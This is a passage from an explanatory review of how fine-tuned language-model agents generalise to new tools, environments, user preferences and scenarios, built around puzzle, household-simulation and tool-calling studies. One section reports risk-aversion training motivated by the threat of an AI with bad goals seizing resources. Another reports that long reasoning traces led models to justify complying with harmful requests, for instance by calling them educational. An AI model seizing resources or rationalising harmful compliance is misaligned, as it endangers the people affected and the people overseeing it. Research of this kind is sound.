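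The next table shows Llama-3.1-8B's scores after GenTool training. The last column shows how much better GenTool does at choosing the right tool than fine-tuning on just one example from each pair, averaged over four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Request | Tool | Test cases | Right tool | Right input names | Match of input values | Lead over plainer fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
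| Seen | Seen | 3,072 | 88.6% | 90.3% | 80.9% | 34.1 points |
| Unseen | Seen | 728 | 91.6% | 94.5% | 88.5% | 3.2 points |
| Seen | Unseen | 2,996 | 92.8% | 85.3% | 76.6% | 18.4 points |
| Unseen | Unseen | 448 | 80.6% | 77.9% | 71.2% | 2.8 points |

Neither a new request nor a new tool alone lowered the model's score for choosing a tool. When both were new, the score was 11 points lower than with only a new request and 12 points lower than with only a new tool. Recognising either the request or the tool seems to be enough for the model.

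The match of input values, however, was 12 points lower with a new tool and a familiar request than with a new request and a familiar tool. This makes sense because a new tool has its own inputs, which the model has to learn from the description. So overall, a new tool lowers performance more than a new request does, but the extra drop comes from using the tool rather than choosing it.

He and colleagues left the untrained models out of this comparison, so some of these differences may have existed before training. The cases with unseen requests and seen tools also include some in which no tool fits. In those cases the model only has to recognise this and answer directly, with no inputs to fill in, which could explain part of the high scores in that row.

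The last column also shows a weakness of plainer fine-tuning, which did almost as well as GenTool on new requests but far worse on requests from the training data. Most likely, the model had learned to associate each of those requests with one answer and repeated it after the available tools had changed. Training on pairs prevents this. It also doubles the number of examples, but this is probably not the main reason for the improvement, since 30% of the paired data was enough to reach 78.6% on choosing tools.

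Fine-tuning on only the original requests, without any weaker tools, had mixed effects across models. This table shows how often each model chose the right tool over the whole test.

| Model | Untrained | Original requests only | One example from each pair | GenTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.0% | 31.6% | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Phi-3.5 (3B) | 24.2% | 55.5% | 80.8% | 87.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.3% | 18.3% | 51.0% | 80.3% |
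| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.5% | 48.1% | 60.5% | 90.2% |

Mistral lost more than half of its accuracy, although 99% of its calls still had the right format. GPT-4o chose the right tool in 75.9% of cases without fine-tuning, and three of the four models needed the full set of pairs to exceed that.

In a further experiment, He and colleagues trained models only on the examples most closely related to the test. Llama-3.1-8B then chose the right tool in 17.1% of cases and Mistral in 11.6%, much less often than before any training. They conclude that the models memorise tools instead of understanding how to use them. The result is good evidence that the models memorise, but it may be weaker evidence that they lack understanding. Many of these examples pair a test request with an answer that is wrong in the test, so a model trained only on them learns to make those mistakes. After training on the full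 set of pairs, the same model did well even when both the request and the tool were new.

The mix of training examples can matter more than which parts of a test case are new. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained only on pairs of a weak and a good tool, it chose correctly in 84.4% of cases where both the request and the tool were new, slightly more than with the full GenTool data. But it chose correctly in only 31.6% of cases where both were familiar. He and colleagues say this is because these pairs don't teach a model to recognise when no tool fits. More data helped most where both request and tool were familiar, while progress on entirely new cases slowed as the training set grew.

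Even the cases where everything is new are fairly close to the training data, because the training set contains a weaker version of the tool and a related request for each one. In the restaurant example, the model might have practised with the tool that lists restaurants before it uses the one that also lists cuisines. Connecting a glucose monitor to an assistant that has only used calendars and shops would be a bigger change from its training.

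Each GenTool case also needs only one call, and no tool runs. The test covers choosing a tool and filling in its inputs, but not planning a series of dependent calls, which Anna's picnic requires. ETAPP's unseen instructions test such planning, but only with the 33 tools used in training.

### A new environment

A new environment can change the possible actions, the feedback and the definition of success all at once. A 2025 experiment measured the effect of such changes using three simulated environments in which a model acts through text. In WebShop, the model searches an online shop and buys a product that matches a description. In ALFWorld, it does household chores, such as cleaning a mug and putting it away. In ScienceWorld, it carries out simple school science experiments.

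The researchers fine-tuned a policy, the model that chooses the actions, on one of three worlds at a time and tested it on all three. They also tried fine-tuning a reward model, a second model that scores the policy's attempts, while leaving the policy unchanged. The table shows the change in score for each world, in points out of 100.

| What the researchers fine-tuned | Training world | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
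|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | WebShop | +3.6 | -34.3 | -44.4 |
| Policy | ALFWorld | -8.4 | +36.5 | -33.2 |
| Policy | ScienceWorld | -42.7 | -35.1 | +20.9 |
| Reward model | WebShop | +9.0 | +5.7 | +16.3 |
| Reward model | ALFWorld | -2.1 | +7.0 | -0.1 |
| Reward model | ScienceWorld | 0.0 | +4.8 | +14.4 |

On average, fine-tuning the policy raised its score by 20 points in the environment it trained on and lowered it by 33 points in the other two. Training on WebShop gave the worst trade-off, with a gain of less than 4 points on WebShop and losses of 34 and 44 points in the other environments.

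The losses in ETAPP were much milder. About half of the gain in proactivity remained in new scenarios, and only training on bare calls lowered any scores. This is probably because ETAPP's new scenarios kept the same tools and the same way of calling them, whereas the three worlds use different commands. In WebShop the model searches and clicks, while in ALFWorld it opens cupboards and picks things up. A model that has learned to search and click may give commands that do nothing in a kitchen, so much of the loss could come from wrong commands rather than bad planning, though the scores alone can't show which.

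The reward model works differently because it never chooses an action. The policy makes five complete attempts at a task, $\tau_1$ to $\tau_5$. The reward model $r_\phi$ gives each attempt a score, and the system keeps the one with the highest:

$$\hat\tau = \arg\max_{k=1,\dots,5} r_\phi(\tau_k)$$

Choosing among five attempts with a reward model is less risky in a new environment than fine-tuning the policy. If the reward model has learned nothing useful about ALFWorld, its choice is no better than a random one, so the result is about as good as the policy's average attempt. The choice does real harm only if the reward model consistently scores bad attempts higher. Fine-tuning lacks this safeguard because it changes every action the policy takes.

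Still, the limited risk explains only part of the result. The reward model trained on WebShop raised scores in both other worlds, and the one trained on ScienceWorld helped in ALFWorld. These two models must have learned something that applies beyond their training tasks, perhaps how to recognise whether an attempt is making progress or repeating itself. The reward model trained on ALFWorld didn't help elsewhere, so transfer also depends on the training task.

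A reward model can only choose among the solutions that the policy produces. If the policy succeeds in one attempt out of ten, five independent attempts include at least one success 41% of the time, and a perfect reward model would pick it. Fine-tuning the policy on ALFWorld brought five times the gain of fine-tuning the reward model on it. Making several attempts is easier in a simulation than in ordinary use, where an assistant can't place five orders and keep only the best one. It could draft five plans before ordering anything, but the reward model would have to judge them without knowing how they would turn out.

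### The same choice at a far larger scale

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained models to choose cautiously between gambles with small prizes, then tested whether they followed the same procedure when the prizes were enormous. They were interested in caution as a safety measure, because an AI system with bad goals might seize resources if it is willing to gamble on success, but a cautious one might accept a smaller, more certain payment for cooperating. Developers can't safely or affordably offer huge real prizes during training, so caution learned at low stakes would have to carry over to high ones.

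The aim was a particular degree of caution, not a refusal to take any risk. The training answers follow the utility function

$$u(x) = -e^{-\alpha x}$$

where $x$ is an amount of money and $\alpha$ is 0.01 per dollar. For a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, the expected value of $e^{-\alpha x}$ is $0.5e^{-1} + 0.5$, or 0.684. A certain payment of $38 gives the same value, so the model should take a sure $40 over the coin flip. By the same formula, a 75% chance of $600 is worth about $138, so the model should turn down a sure $5 to take it.

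The supervised fine-tuning used 1,000 worked answers of this kind, according to a follow-up paper, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026). No prize in the training data exceeded $100, but prizes in the hardest test were up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. No economy could pay such sums, so the prompt included an instruction to treat them as correspondingly large quantities of resources.

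This counts as a new scenario because the task changes while the preference stays the same. The model still has to choose the option with the higher utility, but the amounts are far outside its training range, so it can't copy an old answer or rely on a learned value for a familiar amount such as $40. The preference also has to come from the model's weights, whereas ETAPP puts a user profile in the prompt. Transfer can therefore fail even if the model interprets the question correctly.

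Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the cautious option in about 2% of the cases with astronomical stakes. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to about 70%, as did a variant in which some training questions had two or three equally good options. The rate was 52% with direct preference optimisation and 39% with activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity without changing its weights. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in a smaller and a larger Qwen model, and in Gemma and Llama models.

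The low starting rate probably reflects indifference to risk rather than difficulty with the questions. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that untrained Qwen3 8B valued gambles at within 4% of their average payout, whether the stakes were $10 or $10 million. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, two much stronger models, were slightly cautious at $10 and more cautious at $10 million. Such models might start well above 2%, leaving less room for training to raise the rate.

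Zhang and colleagues describe the transfer as partial. Training raised the model's score by 68 of the 98 points it needed for a perfect score, but the model still made the risky choice in about three cases out of ten, which is a high rate for a safety measure. A system that faced ten such choices, each with an independent 30% chance of a risky decision, would have a 97% chance of making at least one. The researchers don't consider the trained caution reliable enough to serve as a safeguard.

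The larger stakes may not cause all of the remaining failures. If the trained model also makes some risky choices at $100, those mistakes are unrelated to scale, and the scenario gap could be smaller than 30 points.

The test may also be easier than the size of the numbers suggests. Under this utility function, $1,000 is already worth almost as much as any larger sum. Once all prizes are enormous, their sizes barely matter and the best option is usually the one with the smallest chance of a bad outcome. One of the benchmark's questions with medium stakes offers these two options:

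| Option | Chance of winning | Chance of losing $70,000 | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 86%, for $28,000 | 14% | $14,280 |
| Risky | 78%, for $890,000 | 22% | $678,800 |

The utility function ranks the first option higher, despite its far lower average payout. A model could find the answer by comparing 14% with 22%, without calculating any utilities. A habit of picking the safer option might therefore produce much of the transfer. To detect overly cautious models, the benchmark includes separate cases in which the safest option pays too little to be worth choosing.

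Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a reward model, which scored well-judged reasoning above reckless or overcautious reasoning in 99.6% of comparisons. Choosing the better of two answers is easier than writing one, so this result doesn't show that the reward model transferred better than the 70% model.

Dhoot and colleagues tested how far the trained caution depends on the format of the question. They applied Zhang and colleagues' training methods to newer models and changed the questions in four ways:

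- They placed the decision inside a longer piece of work.
- They required the model to act through a tool call.
- They replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely".
- They removed the list of options and let the model divide up a budget as it wished.

The benchmark-trained versions of two Qwen models made the cautious choice in only 46% to 57% of these cases on average. Without a list of options, they often still answered in the format of their training examples and put the whole budget into the gamble.

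Dhoot and colleagues' method trained models on open-ended situations, using a written description of a cautious character instead of worked answers. With the best version of the description, the two Qwen models made the cautious choice in 90% and 95% of the cases. But Gemma-4-31B, trained this way, answered without calculating and was too cautious in every case where the options were almost equally good. For both Gemma models, the versions trained on the benchmark handled the new formats at least as well as those trained with the description, so training on a single format doesn't always limit the behaviour to that format.

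## Why might new preferences be easier than new scenarios?

The most likely explanation is that a model learns during fine-tuning to use the parts of the prompt that vary between training examples, and can ignore the parts that stay the same. User profiles vary, so the model continues to use them, and a new profile is a familiar kind of input. A new scenario can require steps that no demonstration contained, and using the prompt well doesn't supply those steps. Experiments with puzzles and simulated households support both parts of this explanation, but none involved a personal assistant, and other causes could produce the same pattern.

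### Why a model may ignore what never changes

Divide each training prompt into a part $v_i$ that varies between examples and a part $c_0$ that is always the same. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(y_i \mid c_0, v_i)$$

This sum does not depend on what the model would do with a different fixed text $c_1$. A model that uses the fixed text and one that ignores it can therefore reach exactly the same loss, and they behave differently only when that text changes.

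The model can't ignore the profile in the same way, because different users want different answers to the same request, as in FSPO's training. To reduce the loss, it has to use the information about each user in the prompt.

In the prompt template that Hao and colleagues published for ETAPP, the user's profile, detailed preferences, current time and place, available tools and request are blanks filled in for each case. The instructions to personalise and to be proactive never change, and neither does the worked example in the ReAct version, in which the assistant checks a user's health and recent workouts before recommending fruit. If fine-tuning makes the model ignore this fixed text, it will keep checking records even after a developer replaces the instruction to be proactive with one to do only what the user asks.

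The request varies too, so the model probably also learns to read it. But the model can use nearly every profile in the same way, by finding the relevant preference and choosing something that fits it, and it practises this with every training user. Each kind of request may need its own series of steps, so training on 25 scenarios would teach 25 series and perhaps a few general habits. The explanation therefore depends on two claims, that variation teaches a model to read and that reading is not enough when the steps are new.

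### Renamed commands and harder boards

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested both claims with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to choose the right move in each position, using 3,981 correct moves from solved puzzles on a 6-by-6 board with one box. The prompt always gave the same four commands: up, down, left and right.

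They then changed the test in two ways. In one set of tests, they renamed the commands in the prompt, using letters, numbers or a mixture of symbols. The best move stayed the same, but the model had to call it something else. In the other set, they kept the command names but enlarged the board to 10 by 10, added a second box, or did both. The table gives the share of puzzles that Qwen solved after each kind of training.

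| Training | Familiar | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Larger board | Two boxes | Larger board, two boxes | "Fake" test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Answers only, varied command names | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Reasoning traces | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Reasoning traces, varied command names | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0 |

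After training on answers alone, Qwen solved nearly every familiar puzzle but none with renamed commands. The unfamiliar prompt may have stopped the model from finding good moves, or the model may have found the right moves but written them with the old command names.

The "fake" test in the last column distinguishes between these possibilities. The prompt lists numbers as the commands to use, but the puzzle program accepts only the old words. A confused model would fail, as would one that used the numbers, so a model can succeed only by playing well and ignoring the list. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles, so it had kept almost all of its skill and was ignoring the list. Llama showed the same pattern, solving none of the puzzles in the three renamed versions and 90% in the fake one.

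Early in training, both models mostly used the commands given in the prompt, but they stopped doing so as training continued, because fine-tuning on a fixed prompt removed that ability.

Lin and colleagues then varied the command names. For each training example, they drew four random words and stated in the prompt which word meant which direction. Qwen now solved 84% to 92% of the puzzles with renamed commands, none of which it had seen in training, and its score on the fake test fell to zero. This supports the claim about reading. However, its scores on the harder boards were all slightly lower than before, so understanding the commands didn't help it plan around a second box.

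Reasoning traces did help with planning. The researchers produced them by training another model, Qwen3-8B, on the game with reinforcement learning, sampling 16 of its responses to each problem, and keeping the correct ones. With these traces and varied names together, Qwen's scores on the three harder kinds of board rose to 0.74, 0.58 and 0.40.

One result fits this explanation less well. Reasoning traces alone brought Qwen's scores with letters and numbers to 0.73 and 0.80, although the command names had never varied in training. So a model doesn't always ignore fixed text. It may do so mainly when its training answers contain only an action, because writing out a thought lets it restate the commands before choosing one. Llama gained less from reasoning traces. It scored between 0.21 and 0.43 with renamed commands and still solved 32% of the fake puzzles.

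All these scores are somewhat inflated, because Lin and colleagues reported the version of each model with the highest average score across the tests, excluding the fake one. This selection can't explain the zeros, since it would tend to raise scores.

### The same prompt with different values

The second task in the study is a card game in which the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king always count as 10. In some tests, the prompt assigns them other values. Changing the values is closer to a new preference than renaming a command is, because it changes the right answer as well as the wording.

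| Model | Training | Familiar | All count 5 | All count 7 | All count 12 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards | "Fake" test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Answers only | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| Llama | Answers only, varied values | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama | Reasoning traces, varied values | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0 |
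| Qwen | Answers only | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Qwen | Answers only, varied values | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Qwen | Reasoning traces, varied values | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0 |

Llama's results match the Sokoban result almost exactly, but Qwen's don't. After training on answers alone, Qwen solved about a quarter of the problems with new values and scored only 0.01 on the fake test, so it wasn't just counting every face card as 10 and seems to have used the new values at least some of the time. The same fixed prompt led Llama, but not Qwen, to ignore the stated values, and the study doesn't establish why.

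Reading a value from the prompt is not always enough to apply it correctly. After training on answers with varied values, both models solved about two thirds or more of the problems with 5 and 7 but only about a tenth with 12, although the prompt stated all three values equally clearly. None of the training values was higher than 10, so 12 required arithmetic the models hadn't practised. Reasoning traces raised both models' scores with 12 to 0.90.

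An assistant could have the same difficulty with preferences. If Ben's profile lists a preference for high-calorie fruit, the assistant can search the shop as usual and choose differently. A preference for splitting every bill with his flatmate is just as clear, but following it requires a calculation that may not appear in any demonstration.

### Small changes to familiar wording

Models trained to act in simulated worlds show a similar weakness. In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in ALFWorld, the household simulation, by rewording some commands and adjusting the program to accept the new wording. Two of the models they compared, AgentGym and Agent-FLAN, had trained on ALFWorld tasks with the original wording. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

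| Model | Fine-tuned on ALFWorld | Original wording | "Using" for "with" | "Move to" for "go to" | "From X take Y" for "take Y from X" | No space before item numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No | 22.4 | 23.1 | 24.6 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| AgentGym | Yes | 61.9 | 29.1 | 49.2 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Agent-FLAN | Yes | 67.2 | 21.6 | 51.4 | 27.6 | 52.2 |
| AgentRefine | No | 44.8 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 54.5 | 45.5 |

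Changing "with" to "using" in three commands lowered Agent-FLAN's score from 67.2% to 21.6%, slightly below a general-purpose Llama model's score. Over the four changes, AgentGym lost 24 points on average and Agent-FLAN lost 29. (Fu and colleagues report slightly larger average drops because they count retraining without the familiar data as a fifth "perturbation".) The general-purpose model lost less than 2 points, so the new wording wasn't much harder in itself.

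This comparison with an untrained model matters because some changes of wording make a task harder for any model. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced the names of functions with meaningless labels, and scores fell on every dataset tested, severely on two. A drop after renaming therefore does not by itself show that fine-tuning caused the problem. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes a more direct test, which keeps a tool's familiar name but changes its description to forbid its use. A model that calls the tool anyway has relied on the name and ignored the description, much as Qwen ignored the list of commands in Sokoban.

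Fu and colleagues' own model, AgentRefine, held up well under all four changes. They had GPT-4o invent many small worlds, each with its own places, objects and permitted actions, and play through a task in each one. GPT-4o had to make at least two mistakes per task and correct them after feedback from the simulated world. The training then maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i} m_i \log \pi_\theta(T_i, A_i \mid I, h_i)\right]$$

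where $T_i$ and $A_i$ are the thought and action at step $i$, $I$ is the instruction and $h_i$ is everything that happened earlier. The factor $m_i$ is 1 if the action was right and 0 if it was a mistake. The model thus sees the mistakes in the history but learns to produce only the corrections. When the researchers trained it to produce the mistakes as well, its success rate in ALFWorld fell from 48.5% to 29.9%.

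The AgentRefine paper attributes the model's stability to practice in correcting mistakes, but that practice made little difference in a smaller experiment with 8,000 examples. The average success rate across the original and reworded versions of ALFWorld was 48.5% with the corrections and 48.8% when the data was regenerated without any mistakes. The variety of invented worlds in the training data is a more likely explanation. Each world has its own list of actions, so the model has to read the list it is given instead of memorising one fixed set. AgentRefine also never trained on ALFWorld, so it had not learned patterns specific to that world.

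In four other simulated worlds, the corrections raised the average share of a task that the model completed by 5 to 12 points. Without them, a model may never see an error message in training, so it may not learn how to respond to one. In a text adventure, for example, Agent-FLAN kept trying to enter a cell and checking which actions were valid, without changing its plan. In a world of science experiments, it looked for drawers and countertops, which existed only in ALFWorld.

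A model that ignores a fixed instruction can also appear robust to changes in its wording. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, used LoRA to train Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each training run used one fixed instruction, and the test used ten paraphrases of it. Before training, the smallest model's ranking score, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 across the paraphrases. After training with one of the instructions, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.55. The 4-billion-parameter model also became less sensitive to wording, while the 8-billion-parameter model showed no reliable change.

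Since all ten paraphrases mean the same thing, a model can ignore them without doing worse. Choi's result is consistent with the model ignoring them, but equally consistent with it having come to understand the task better. The result can also depend on how sensitivity is measured. On a second task, the largest model seemed more sensitive after training when it wrote its answers freely, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers.

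### How closely does the puzzle resemble a personal assistant?

Renamed commands are only partly analogous to new preferences, and harder boards only partly analogous to new scenarios. Training with varied command names matches ETAPP most closely, because ETAPP's demonstrations came from several users with different profiles. After that training, Qwen did well with new names and poorly on harder boards. Similarly, the ETAPP model kept more of its proactivity gain with a new user than in a new scenario. Training with fixed command names is like training an assistant only on demonstrations from Anna. By analogy, that assistant would keep recommending Anna's berries to Ben.

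A real preference is usually harder for a model to handle than a renamed command. The model has to work out which of the shop's products suit a low-sugar diet, whereas it can simply look up a command in a list. Harder boards are a narrower change than most new scenarios, because the rules, the goal and the four possible moves stay the same and the model only has to plan further ahead. Ordering a picnic for forty people instead of four would be a similar change, whereas going from recommending fruit to ordering a picnic involves different tools and dependencies.

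The analogy also depends on the prompt containing everything the model needs to know about the user. The prompts in Yang and colleagues' phone study lacked some of that information, so the explanation predicts a loss with new users there, and the researchers found one.

Reading and planning are also not necessarily separate skills that a developer can train one at a time. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which reinforcement learning covered the relevant kind of task, the new interface, or both. Training on both had an effect 17.6 points smaller than the sum of the two separate effects (95% interval 9.1 to 27.0), so training on one may partly replace training on the other. On an outside benchmark for customer-service agents, none of these effects was clearly different from zero.

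### Other explanations for the same pattern

ETAPP's result has at least three other possible explanations. New scenarios may be a larger change than new users. The base model may already have been able to read a profile. Or the scoring may reward steps that the model memorised. All three could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions, as the table shows.

| Explanation | If all demonstrations came from Anna | If a new user's wishes changed the steps | If each user had separate key points |
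|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads what varied in training | Ben gets Anna's berries | Poor results, unless training users also differed in their steps | The scenario gap remains |
| New scenarios are a larger change | Ben loses little, because his request needs the same steps | As hard as a new scenario with equally different steps | The scenario gap remains |
| The base model could already read profiles | Ben gets suitable fruit | Good results if the profile spells out the steps | The scenario gap remains |
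| The scoring rewards memorised steps | Ben's proactivity score stays high | Low scores, because the memorised steps no longer fit | The scenario gap shrinks |

The size of the change can't explain the Sokoban results on its own. After training with fixed command names, Qwen failed every puzzle with renamed commands but solved 64% of puzzles on the larger board. After training with varied names, it solved at least 84% with renamed commands and 53% on the larger board. The tests were the same both times, so the size of each change was too, but renamed commands went from being harder than the larger board to being easier. Agent-FLAN's trouble with the word "using" is further evidence that a tiny change can greatly reduce performance if it affects something that was constant in training.

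In ETAPP, however, size may still matter a good deal, because a new scenario changes the steps far more than a new user does.

There is also good evidence that base models can read profiles. The untrained ETAPP model scored around 3 out of 5 on personalisation with ReAct, about twice its score on proactivity. Zhao and colleagues' untrained Mistral model followed 90% of stated preferences once it was reminded to. If this ability fully explained why new preferences are easier, it wouldn't matter how many users the demonstrations covered.

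The Sokoban study suggests that it does matter, because training can override such an ability. Lin and colleagues also tried penalising the model for moving its weights far from their original values. With a mild penalty, Qwen still solved 99% of familiar puzzles. It also solved 67% of puzzles with numbered commands, up from none after ordinary training, but only 17% of those with letters. These figures call for some caution because the paper's results for a related penalty contain identical rows for both models, probably by mistake. On this evidence, the base model supplies the ability to read instructions, and variation in the training data helps preserve it.

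That makes the length of training relevant. In this experiment, ordinary training reduced all the scores with renamed commands to zero after five passes through the Sokoban data, or about 155 weight updates. ETAPP's training took about 80 updates, with LoRA and a different learning rate. It may have been too brief to do much harm, in which case the model might have read new profiles well even if it had trained on a single user.

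The scoring explanation applies specifically to ETAPP. Memorised look-ups can earn proactivity points for any user, so if this explanation is right, the scenario gap should be larger for proactivity than for personalisation. It is larger in all three formats, although by only 0.09 points in the version without written reasoning. Sokoban doesn't have this scoring problem, because a program checks whether the boxes are on their squares. Even so, once the names had varied in training, the model did worse on harder boards than on new names. Scoring therefore can't be the general reason for the pattern, but it could account for part of the proactivity gap in ETAPP.

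## Which changes to training improve transfer to new scenarios?

The largest improvement so far comes from training the model to use records of similar past tasks, which software adds to its prompt. In a household simulation, this raised success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 2–34% to 74–92%, but only when the records included examples of those kinds. Longer training can also help, mainly with strong models and good demonstrations. The case for reinforcement learning is weaker than it looked in early 2025.

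### Training for longer

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested whether short training runs make transfer look worse than it is. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long reasoning traces written by a larger model, keeping only solutions with correct final answers. They trained the model for eight passes through the data, with 80 weight updates per pass.

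The next table shows how the scores changed, averaged over three training runs. Only the first test is in maths, so the others measure transfer.

| Updates | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Average length of science answers, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
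| 40 | 88.1% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 45.4% | 19,200 |
| 80 | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 160 | 93.4% | 48.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 14,100 |
| 320 | 94.9% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
| 640 | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

All four scores fell at first and later rose above their starting level. After one full pass through the training data, the model had made almost three quarters of its final gain in maths, but only about a quarter of its final gain in programming and a fifth in science. It was still worse at following instructions than before training. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded that the training transferred poorly.

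Long answers probably explain part of the dip. Early in training, the model wrote very long answers without using the extra text well. After 40 updates, for example, it ran out of tokens on a geometry problem before giving an answer. The fully trained model made a mistake on the same problem, noticed it by trying a second method, and corrected it.

Repeating a small dataset also worked better than going through a large one once. With 640 updates of 32 examples each, eight passes through about 2,500 problems gave scores of 59.9% in science and 51.7% in programming, compared with 46.8% and 45.4% for a single pass through 20,000 problems. This is encouraging for developers who have few demonstrations, but training can go on too long. With 16 passes and a high learning rate that never decreased, scores eventually fell even in maths.

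### Was ETAPP's training too short?

Hao and colleagues' three passes through 841 examples took about 80 updates, as many as one of Ren and colleagues' passes, but that doesn't put the two models at the same point on the curve. Each ETAPP update used 32 examples instead of 256, so the whole run processed about 2,500 examples, counting repeats, compared with about 20,500 in one of Ren and colleagues' passes. ETAPP's demonstrations are also mostly short tool calls, which are unlikely to cause the same surge in answer length. In both formats with written reasoning, the model already scored higher on new scenarios than before training.

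*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison, as it fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B using LoRA with the same rank and $\alpha$ as ETAPP. It trained the model for 50 passes on tasks in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the simulated household and science worlds from earlier sections, and tested it repeatedly along the way. The model's loss on held-out demonstrations reached a minimum within the first few passes and then rose, but its success on unfamiliar kinds of task often kept improving well beyond ten passes, with occasional sharp drops.

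Loss and success can diverge because the loss penalises any action that differs from the demonstrated one, even if it would also complete the task. Developers who stop training when the loss starts to rise may therefore miss the version that transfers best. It is safer to save several versions during training and test each on held-out scenarios.

These results suggest that three passes may have been too few to show how well ETAPP's training could transfer. More passes might not reduce the scenario gap, however, because scores on seen scenarios could also rise. More passes could also do harm, as in Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiment, where longer training on bare answers with a fixed prompt removed the model's ability to follow renamed commands. ETAPP's version without written reasoning already gave less complete answers in new scenarios after three passes. This decline could be temporary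 or the start of lasting damage, and finding out would require tests at later points in training.

### Stronger models and better demonstrations

Ren and colleagues also trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the same maths data. The version with 14 billion parameters improved on a wide range of tests, and the versions with 8 and 4 billion improved less. The smallest, with 1.7 billion, barely improved or got worse, even in maths. Smaller models also kept writing long answers until later in training. The researchers think that weaker models copy the length and style of the reasoning without learning to check their work or abandon a failed approach.

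The best evidence that strong models can transfer a procedure comes from Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solving it takes trial and error but almost no factual knowledge. After training only on this game, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved from 37.5% to 43.8% in programming and from 77.8% to 91.5% on MATH500. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, improved only from 53.7% to 54.5% on MATH500. A model apparently needs to know enough about a new subject to use the procedure there.

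The quality of the demonstrations also affects transfer. When the researchers kept the maths problems but used short human solutions, some with missing steps, Qwen3's programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. It rose to 40.3% with a model's complete step-by-step solutions, and to 55.1% when the long reasoning was included as well. A developer with a small budget therefore has reason to check each demonstration carefully before paying for more.

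However, long reasoning traces also made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. The trained 14-billion-parameter model justified complying, for instance by calling the request educational, in 67.3% of its responses, compared with 6.3% before training and 31.0% after training without the long reasoning. A developer who trains an assistant on long reasoning traces should therefore test its refusals again.

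### Training with retrieved episodes

ALFWorld's official test of unseen tasks is easy for fine-tuned models because the training data includes the same kinds of task. Ferraz and colleagues therefore made a harder test. They trained models on moving an object, cleaning an object before putting it away, and examining an object under a lamp, then tested them on heating an object, cooling an object, and putting away two objects. They divided ScienceWorld's tasks similarly.

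Their method, ExpRAG-LoRA, combines fine-tuning with a store of past episodes. Each episode records a task and the actions and observations that followed. An embedding model turns the description of each stored task into a vector $e_i$ and the new task's description into a vector $\phi(q)$. The software then selects the $K$ episodes with the largest dot products:

$$(\tau^1,\dots,\tau^K)=\underset{i}{\operatorname{arg\,topK}}\;\phi(q)\cdot e_i$$

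In the fine-tuning experiments, $K$ was 2. Retrieval can help a model that never trained with it, but Ferraz and colleagues also added retrieved episodes to every training prompt so that the model practised using them. The store contained only the familiar kinds of task during training, and they replaced it with one containing the unfamiliar kinds for the test.

The next table shows how often each model completed the unfamiliar kinds of task. "1M" marks a version of Qwen built for very long prompts.

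| World | Model | Untrained | Untrained, with retrieval | LoRA | LoRA, retrieval added afterwards | LoRA trained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Ministral 3-8B | 0.0% | 47.5% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.5% |
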